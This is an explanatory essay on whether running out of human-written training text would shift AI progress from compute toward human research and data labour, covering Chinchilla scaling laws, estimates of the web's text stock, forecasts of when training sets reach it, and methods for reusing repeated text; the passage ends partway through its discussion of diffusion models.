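# Would a shortage of training data make AI progress depend on human labour again, rather than on compute?

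## What does it mean for AI progress to be limited by compute, data or human labour?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers feed an enormous amount of text to a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand. Building a model takes computing power ("compute"), text to learn from, and people. In the early 2020s, most of the improvement came from using more compute on more text.

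Compute can keep growing as long as someone pays for the chips and electricity, but the supply of human writing is harder to increase. If developers run short of it, extra compute might still produce progress in some other way. Or progress might come to depend on people, either researchers with better ideas or experts who write new training material. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms and one formula.

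### How developers train a model

A model reads text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the average for English at about 0.8 words per token, so a 70,000-word novel is just under 90,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This happens trillions of times. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers, people's judgements of its answers,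 and practice tasks that a program can mark automatically.

Pretraining and post-training need different resources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It describes post-training as "moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive", and attributes a growing share of recent gains to it. So a shortage of web text would affect pretraining first, while post-training already depends partly on human labour.

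Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple way to estimate it:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6ND in total.

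The compute needed to train a model depends on the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. A developer with ten times the compute can train a model ten times larger on the same text. Training a model of the same size on ten times the text, or choosing something in between, requires new text.

### The scaling law

How should a developer divide the compute? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for a formula that would predict how well each one did. Their measure was the loss, the usual gauge of prediction error. To get it, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over a lot of text. A loss of 1.8 means that the model typically gave the right token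 a probability of about 17 percent. Lower is better. The formula they fitted is an example of a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because many different words can follow the same text. A/N^a is the extra error from using a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on a finite amount of text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, at rates that depend on the exponents a and b. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

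Gopher, a large model of the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a size term of about 0.05 and a data term of about 0.25, so most of the removable error came from too little training data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the same amount of compute to train a model with 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Developers adopted the rule of thumb of using about 20 tokens per parameter and increasing size and data in equal proportion.

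The following example uses a more modern scale, and is an illustration, not a forecast for any real model. Training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying that compute by ten gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.034 | 0.094 | 1.818 |
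| Ten times more, all on size | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.015 | 0.094 | 1.800 |
| Ten times more, split evenly | 3.2 trillion | 32 trillion | 0.023 | 0.068 | 1.781 |
| Ten times more, all on data | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.034 | 0.049 | 1.773 |
| Unlimited, all on size | no limit | 10 trillion | 0 | 0.094 | 1.784 |

Using all the compute to increase model size lowers the loss by about 0.018. Splitting the same compute between model size and data lowers it by about 0.037, twice as much. Only 0.128 of the starting loss can be removed at all, so the split removes 29 percent of the removable loss, compared with 14 percent for size alone.

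The last row matters most for a data shortage. With text fixed at ten trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.094 however large the model is, so the loss cannot fall below 1.784. Splitting ten times the compute between a larger model and three times the text brings the loss down to 1.781. On these constants, a developer stuck at ten trillion tokens could not match that result with any amount of compute.

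The published Chinchilla constants are unreliable at the third decimal place. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the constants fit them badly, because rounding had distorted the constants and the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The constants also imply an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20, so they overstate the value of text.

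With the refitted constants, loss in the same example falls by 0.018 for size alone and 0.023 for the split, so the split still wins, but by much less. The floor on loss is now lower than the loss the split achieves, so a bigger model trained on the original ten trillion tokens could match the split. It would need about 39 trillion parameters, and therefore about 39 times the starting compute, compared with ten times for the split. Extra compute can therefore make up for a data shortage, at least for the first step, whereas with the older constants no amount of compute could.

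Both versions also apply the formula far outside the range where it was tested. The largest model in the original fit had about 16 billion parameters, roughly a sixtieth of the starting model here, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated in compute. The formula's broad shape is better supported. Kaplan and colleagues had already found diminishing returns when either model size or data grows while the other stays fixed, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds despite sizeable errors in the original parameter counts.

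The formula has two further limits. It assumes every token is new, so it doesn't predict what happens when a model trains on the same text more than once. The loss it predicts is also only loosely related to usefulness, because particular skills can appear suddenly while the average error falls gradually.

### When an input is binding

The binding input is the one that would speed progress most if each input were raised by one percent. At the starting point of the example, with the original constants, one percent more text lowers the loss about 2.3 times as much as one percent more parameters. With the refitted constants, the ratio is only about 1.2, so the two inputs are close to balanced. If the model is made ten times larger but trained on the same text, the ratio rises to about 5 with the original constants and about 2.7 with the refitted ones.

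As a model grows relative to the amount of text it is trained on, adding more text has a growing advantage over making the model larger, though extra size still helps a bit. Being "limited by data" is therefore a matter of degree, and two people can reasonably disagree about what is holding back the same laboratory.

A developer can have a large data term without facing a shortage of data. Gopher's data term was five times its size term, but its developers could get more text for almost nothing. The data wall is the point at which a developer can no longer get more useful human-made training data fast enough to keep up with its compute. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Under the equal-proportion rule, text has to grow by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2, each year to keep up. Datasets have grown by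 a factor of about 2.5 a year. That was easy while developers were using a small part of the public web, which holds very roughly hundreds of trillions of tokens, but it gets harder as datasets grow.

Many developers also use more text than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. This practice, called overtraining, means that developers will run out of text sooner.

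### Where people come in

Nothing in the scaling law stands for human labour. People act on it from outside, and they do so in more than one way.

Research labour, the work of designing algorithms, experiments and training methods, changes the constants. If a better method raised the exponent b from 0.28 to 0.30 and changed nothing else, the data term in the example would drop from 0.094 to 0.052, a bigger improvement than the even split achieved with ten times the compute. Nobody knows how to produce such a change on demand, but it illustrates how much a better method can help when the amount of text is fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes such improvements by their compute efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance. A gain of three means matching the old result with a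 third of the compute.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Finding out which ideas work at large scale takes experiment compute, which is compute used to test ideas rather than to train or serve a released model. A laboratory that seems to be short of ideas may therefore be partly short of the compute to test them.

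Data labour is the work of producing training data by writing examples, judging answers, and building practice tasks and the programs that grade them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. The line between data labour and research labour is a little blurry, but more data labour generally means more hours from more people, while a research idea can be copied for free. An engineer who designs a better filter for web pages is doing research labour, even though the result is better data, because the filter works on any number of pages once it exists, whereas a banker who builds a spreadsheet has produced only that spreadsheet.

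Language models also depend on the past labour of people who wrote text on the web. AI developers got nearly all of this text for free. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models from 2016 to 2024. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, writing the text would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

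On the same assumptions, the ten trillion tokens of the worked example would cost about $17 billion, or a year of full-time typing for more than two million people. That estimate covers only typing, with no time to think about what to write. Kandpal and Raffel note that one edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, at 40 million words, cost $32 million to produce. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would cost over $6 trillion. So the era of scaling did depend on a huge amount of human labour, but other people had done the work earlier and for other reasons. A data wall might bring back a dependence on new labour that somebody has to pay for, though hiring people to write another web is not a realistic form of it.

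### What kind of data is short

Whether paid work can ease a data shortage depends on what is missing. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

A developer with a shortage of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. This quantity is D in the scaling law, and paying people to write more text looks like a hopeless way to increase it.

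Improving data quality means teaching the same skills with better material, for example by adding experts' worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or by removing junk. There is no agreed way to measure quality. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition they admit is vague, that the better of two similarly sized datasets is the one that produces the better model. This is circular for anyone deciding which data to buy before training a model, but it captures why a small amount of expert work can be worth more than a much larger amount of forum posts.

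Coverage concerns skills that the existing data does not show. The web has little on how to operate the machines in a particular factory. It has plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of an analyst building one step by step. The scaling law does not measure this gap, because it describes error on the kind of text the model trained on, and a model could predict web pages very well without being trained on a skill that nobody wrote down. Forethought thinks that limits on quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Its example of a coverage gap is AI research, where code is abundant but demonstrations of good research judgement are scarce.

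A shortage of training data could lead to several situations, probably in some mixture. Progress could be limited by researchers, because only new methods would get more out of a fixed stock of text. This is roughly the return to an "age of research" that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described. Progress could also be limited by data workers, with AI systems gaining new skills about as fast as experts can write the examples and build the tasks. Compute could remain the main limit if developers can use more chips to get more learning from repeated text, machine-written text or automatically graded practice. Or AI systems could do the work of both researchers and data workers, inventing the methods and producing the data. Forethought expects data shortages to slow this process but not stop it.

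## How much human-written text is left to train on?

The best-known estimate is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues published it in 2024 as a revision of their 2022 forecast, and they expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. By late 2026, the largest training sets that developers had disclosed held a little under 50 trillion tokens. The margin is smaller than it looks, because the 300 trillion figure counts the same text several times. Counted once, the stock of decent public text is probably nearer 80 to 100 trillion tokens.

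### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's search index. They took a word, measured the share of pages containing it in a large sample, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Across 100 words, the median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. However, the counts Google supplies to programmers are about double those on its ordinary results page, and the estimate uses the larger ones.

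An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each term brings the median to 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Two cross-checks give a lower and an upper limit. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets start, holds about 130 trillion tokens, so the indexed web must hold at least that much. The upper limit is based on the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. Users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and adding earlier years in proportion to the number of users gives a total of about 3,100 trillion. Much of that text is behind logins.

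### From raw text to usable text

A lot of web text is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues looked at experiments that trained models on web text filtered more and more strictly. In one, the best model was trained on only a tenth of the original text. They concluded that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of the web, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They then multiplied this amount of text by three to five, because a model can learn something from training on the same text more than once.

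At the middle of each range, 20 percent of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and four times that is about 400 trillion. The published figure of 300 trillion is close enough, given how wide the ranges are. Dividing the published figure by four gives 75 trillion tokens of distinct text. A developer who wanted only the best tenth of the web would have about 50 trillion.

The 2022 version of the forecast was much more pessimistic. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust it by 2024. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which it had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and papers, which Villalobos and colleagues say raised their estimate fivefold. Researchers had also found that repeating text did little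 harm, which raised the estimate another two to five times. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on how well researchers can use the web, and research labour has already enlarged it far more than new writing has.

### When demand catches up

To forecast demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. The first extends the past trend. The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The second starts from forecasts of training compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, so the formula C = 6ND becomes

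D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would then use about 400 trillion tokens. The two projections roughly agree until about 2030, when limits on chips, power and money slow the second one. The median crossing date is 2028.

A simplified version of the trend projection shows how much each assumption matters. It starts with demand of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and multiplies that by 2.4 every year until it reaches 300 trillion. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

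| Assumption | Years after 2024 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.9 | 2028 |
| Stock of 100 trillion | 2.6 | 2027 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion | 5.3 | 2029 |
| No credit for repeating text (75 trillion) | 2.3 | 2026 |
| Half of the stock becomes unavailable | 3.1 | 2027 |
| Training sets grow 1.9-fold a year | 5.3 | 2029 |
| Training sets grow 3-fold a year | 3.1 | 2027 |
| Models overtrained 5 times | 3.0 | 2027 |
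| Models overtrained 100 times | 1.3 | 2025 |

If the stock of text were ten times larger, demand would reach it only 2.6 years later, because demand grows so fast. How developers train matters about as much as the size of the web. Overtraining 100 times means using 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. For the same compute, that takes ten times as much text (the square root of 100), which would cancel out the gain from a tenfold larger web.

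### The forecast at the end of 2026

The starting case implies a largest training set of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which quotes developers' own reports up to February 2026, and later announcements give these figures:

| Model | Developer | Released | Trillions of tokens | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 | Pretraining |
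| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 | 119 languages and dialects |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 | About half is mixed images and text |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | Pretraining |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 45 | Text, images, audio and video |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 2026 | 48 | Text, multimodal and later stages |

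The DeepSeek figure comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the largest figure, 48 trillion tokens, comes from *MiMo V2.5*, the documentation Xiaomi published with the model. That record is a little below the trend. If the simple projection restarts from that record, the crossing comes about two years later, still in 2028.

Reported training totals overstate how much human text these models were trained on. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, points out that Inkling's total includes audio and video, and that the documentation on its training data contains almost nothing of interest. Some totals also include text written by other models. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and the tracker lists over 8 trillion machine-generated tokens for that dataset. In the training data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, web and question-answering text makes up only about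 a quarter of the bytes, and the rest is mostly reasoning, code, mathematics and rewritten material. Totals also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but other developers' tokenizers would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

Disclosed training sets also seem to be growing more slowly. The record rose from 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024 to 40 trillion the following April, but has risen by only a fifth since then. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes a pause in pretraining growth to a shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A developer that isn't making its pretraining runs much bigger doesn't need much more text, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that text is running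 out.

The bigger problem with this check is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI had used all of that compute for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, in line with the disclosed training set sizes.

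OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b suggests a much higher number. OpenAI disclosed that training this fairly small model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters on each token. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed and pretraining took all of that time, the 6ND formula gives roughly 100 or 200 trillion tokens, depending on the numerical precision OpenAI used. This is a guess based on other guesses. But if it is even half right, OpenAI had by 2025 trained a model on about as many tokens as all the decent public text contains, presumably including much repeated and machine-written text. That would also fit the last row of the first table, in which heavy overtraining reaches the limit in 2025.

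### Is there already enough for the largest runs?

People on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is often discussed, have argued for years about how soon training text will run out. One side says the best models already use nearly all the good text, so extending the trend line ignores that one of its inputs is about to run out. The other side says money will run out first. Under the equal-proportion rule, using twice as much text takes four times as much compute, and training on each text about four times is nearly as good as having four times as much text. This side concludes that there is enough public text for training runs costing $100 billion.

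Part of the disagreement is about what "the internet" means. Sceptics of the data wall point out that claims about using most of the internet usually mean most of Common Crawl, and that Google's index might be ten times larger. Others reply that ten times as much data wouldn't last long at the current rate of growth, and that pages missing from Common Crawl are probably worse. But a page may be missing for reasons unrelated to its quality, because what a crawler finds depends on where it starts. The Internet Archive's crawls, for example, cover Chinese sites better because its staff chose more Chinese starting points.

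The amount of compute that a fixed stock of text can support also depends on the design of the model. Most large models are now sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. One estimate from the forum puts the best ratio for sparse models of this general kind at about 120 tokens per active parameter, instead of 20. With 400 trillion tokens, repeats included, a ratio of 20 allows a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100 times Grok 4's compute. A ratio of 120 allows only 8 × 10^27, or 16 times. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 100-fold in almost three years and 16-fold in less than two.

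The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029. It expects that, at about the same time, companies will become unable to keep raising their spending at the current pace, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The argument in the comments for caring about unique text is that new text continues to produce progress, though slowly and expensively, while repeated text stops helping sooner. The optimists are probably right that there is enough public text for the next large training runs, but they are assuming that developers will repeat text and won't overtrain their biggest models too much.

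### Blocked, licensed and machine-written pages

Estimates of how much text is on the web include text that developers may not be allowed to use. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay out, or put their pages behind a login. Publishers have sued some AI companies and sold licences to others. Based on the first table, losing half of the usable text to such barriers would bring the crossing forward by about ten months. That calculation treats all usable text as equally good, so the effect would be larger if the best sites were the ones lost.

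In the extreme case, a developer that used only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed would have 2 or 3 percent of the decent public text. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues collected about two trillion tokens of such text in a dataset called Common Corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a similar collection of eight terabytes from 30 sources. Two models with seven billion parameters, one trained on one trillion tokens of this collection and the other on two trillion, did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and similar compute budgets, which is a respectable result for 2023. Meta also used two trillion tokens for Llama 2, according to Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, but the largest disclosed training sets are now more than 20 times that size.

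Copyrighted text can be very expensive for a developer that pirates it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. For a book the length of an ordinary novel, that is over three cents a token. A trillion tokens would cost more than $30 billion at that rate, and half a million novels contain only about 45 billion tokens, a thousandth of the largest disclosed training set. The settlement is a poor guide to what a licence would cost, however. Buying and scanning second-hand books also looks much cheaper, and the judge in the case had ruled that training on books the company had bought and scanned was fair use.

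AI-written pages are a newer problem. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Ten percent showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Earlier samples suggest that few of these are false alarms, because the same program flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the 2026 samples, it flagged about 10 percent of pages on .com sites, 4.6 percent on .org sites and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

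Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share is over a third. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. The Pew Research Center says 10 to 15 percent of pages have one, and that these pages aren't a random sample of the web.

AI-generated pages reduce the supply of new human text but not the existing stock, and new text was already arriving far too slowly to meet demand. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, while demand was growing by 140 percent. If the stock would otherwise have grown by 5 percent a year and AI pages cut that growth by a third, demand would overtake the stock about one month earlier. Developers who want recent human writing now also have to separate it from a growing amount of machine text with imperfect detectors. Archives from before 2022 have become more valuable because they don't need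 this sorting.

### Books, video and private messages

Books are probably the most attractive source of more text, but a fairly small one. Google counted about 130 million distinct titles worldwide in 2010, which at 90,000 tokens each would come to about 12 trillion tokens. Adding them might improve a training set a good deal, since books are long and usually edited, but they would meet only a few months of growth in demand at the trend rate.

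People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Villalobos and colleagues treated each second as equivalent to 30 tokens of text and put the world's stock of video at 1,350 trillion tokens, with another 300 trillion for images. They chose 30 as a compromise between two very different estimates of how much information a picture contains, so these totals could easily be several times too high or too low. They also noted that most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech. Speech amounts to at most four or five tokens a second, so ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours a minute can't contain more than about 50 trillion tokens of speech. The true figure must be far lower, because a lot of video is music, silence or people repeating each other.

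Developers already use some of this material, as Inkling and MiMo-V2.5 show. It is less clear whether pictures teach a model much of what it would otherwise have learned from text. Video is easier to produce than writing. Camera makers produced about seven billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times the existing stock, though most of that footage would be of little use for training.

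Private text is the largest reserve of writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) and messaging apps about another quadrillion. The platform estimate is very rough. Extrapolating from Facebook's share of web traffic gives 3,000 trillion tokens, but extrapolating from Reddit's gives 140 trillion. The messaging estimate wrongly converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when at 0.8 words per token it should be about seven. Correcting this raises the messaging estimate by more than half, but that makes little difference because even the full private stock would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

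No developer could get all private text, because rival companies own different parts of it and their users never agreed to have a model trained on their messages. Much of it is also trivial, such as messages saying that someone is running late. Business records may show how people do skilled work, which makes them more promising for teaching models particular skills than for increasing the amount of training text.

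### What has run out, and what costs more

Public human text as a whole had not run out by the end of 2026, at least for developers that publish their figures. But developers have almost no room left to expand their training sets with new text used only once. If the trend continues, training sets will grow from 48 trillion tokens to 75 trillion in about six months and 100 trillion in about ten. After that, keeping up the same growth rate will require repeating text, using lower-quality pages, or turning to video and machine-generated material. Companies that heavily overtrain their models may have reached that point already.

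High-quality text that somebody owns and recent text that a person certainly wrote have both become more expensive. Developers can still buy, license or filter more of both, but no source is large enough to let training data keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long. All the world's books, half the web and the private messages of several billion people would each change the projected date when text runs out by between a few months and a year and a half. The value of repeated text matters more, because without it the simple projection has text running out in 2026 instead of 2028.

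## How far can extra compute make up for missing text?

A developer that runs short of new text can use extra compute to get more from the text it already has. The simplest way is to train on it repeatedly. This works almost as well as training on new text for about four passes, after which the returns fall quickly. Researchers have since found better ways to reuse text, which in small experiments increase the effective size of a dataset by a further factor of two to five. That would delay a shortage by one to two and a half years if compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year. However, the largest gains require far more compute per token than any developer could now apply to the whole web.

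### What repeated text is worth

Much of the evidence on repeating text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to about nine billion parameters. Some models saw only fresh text, and others saw a smaller amount over several epochs (full passes over the dataset). In the largest comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion.

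They assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repeats gives approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (one fewer than the number of epochs), and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The experiments gave R* = 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the last. For a dataset of one trillion tokens, the formula gives:

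| Epochs | Worth in fresh tokens | Average value per token processed | Value of one more epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 trillion | 93% | 80% |
| 16 | 10.6 trillion | 66% | 37% |
| 40 | 15.2 trillion | 38% | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 trillion | 0% | 0% |

For a model of fixed size, going from four epochs to 16 takes four times the compute and gives 2.8 times the effective text. Going from 16 to 40 takes 2.5 times the compute and gives only 1.4 times the effective text.

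In this formula, repeating text helps less and less but never does harm. In practice a model can overfit, memorising accidental details of its training text and getting worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen in some runs and left most of them out when they fitted the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting back in. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to one billion parameters, on 50 million to six billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Fitting the 2023 formula to these runs gave R* = 7.75, which makes 16 epochs worth 7.6 times the text instead of 10.6, and even then the formula described the repeated runs poorly. They replaced it with a version of the original scaling law that counts repeats as fresh text but adds a penalty:

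L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The last term is the damage from overfitting. It grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text, because a larger model can memorise more. Each extra epoch reduces the data term by less than the one before, while the overfitting term keeps growing, so eventually another epoch makes the model worse. With their constants, a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens reaches that point after about eight epochs, and a model ten times larger would reach it after about two.

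Muennighoff and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a developer short of text should train a smaller model for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to scaling constants borrowed from another team's experiments, and found that constants fitted to the 2023 runs favour larger models and fewer epochs. They also tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and the same compute. The 2023 formula led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which had a loss of 2.96. Their own formula led to a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which had a lower loss of 2.88.

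### Making models memorise less

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorising. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This tends to erase accidental patterns but not those that the text keeps reinforcing. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a habit from when they rarely repeated training text.

The usual weight decay is much too weak for repeated text, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They tested how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, however many epochs they chose. The best weight decay for the largest models was over 30 times higher, and with it performance kept improving as models grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter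 model was then as good as the usual recipe would have been with 2.09 times the text. They estimate that an infinitely large model would raise that figure only to 2.29, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model already had most of the benefit.

They got further by training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so together they capture more of the text. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each were worth having 3.75 times as much text. With no limit on the number or size of the models, the estimated figure is 5.17 times. The error that adding models can remove is roughly inversely proportional to the number of models, so two models give about half of the possible gain from ensembling and five give about 80 percent.

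An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every model in it has to process every request. Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, removes most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size and kept 83 percent of the improvement. The single model trained partly on text the ensemble had generated, so this is also a mild use of synthetic data.

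Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. On 250 million unique tokens, doubling compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP left the loss at about 3.13 or 3.14 with the usual weight decay, but lowered it from 3.08 to 3.01 with strong weight decay. Researchers made the extra compute useful by changing one setting, although the same change makes a model worse if it is trained on each text only once.

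Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added another kind of regularisation. Their method trains on each passage both intact and with random tokens hidden, so the model can't rely too much on accidental details. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Across the larger datasets they tried, up to 400 million tokens, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The model's score on a reading test also rose from 45 to 55 percent, but this isn't very meaningful, because the questions were yes-or-no and guessing gets 50.

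They also found that additional text helped larger models more, whereas under the original scaling law the benefit is the same for every model size. This finding is less encouraging for developers hoping to make up for a shortage of text with compute, because enlarging their models on a fixed dataset also makes new text more valuable.

The largest gain in these experiments was in mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued training a three-billion-parameter model from Meta on four billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. They count this as needing 17.5 times less data. But the model with more data used the default settings, and much of the gain came from updating the model after smaller batches of text.

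### Diffusion models

Most language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens in a passage, using the words on both sides. The share hidden varies from a few tokens to nearly all of them. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new task every time.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. For the diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 100 epochs, and R* was about 500. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data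 Learners*, found that a diffusion model trained on half a billion unique tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. In their largest test, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on ten billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests.

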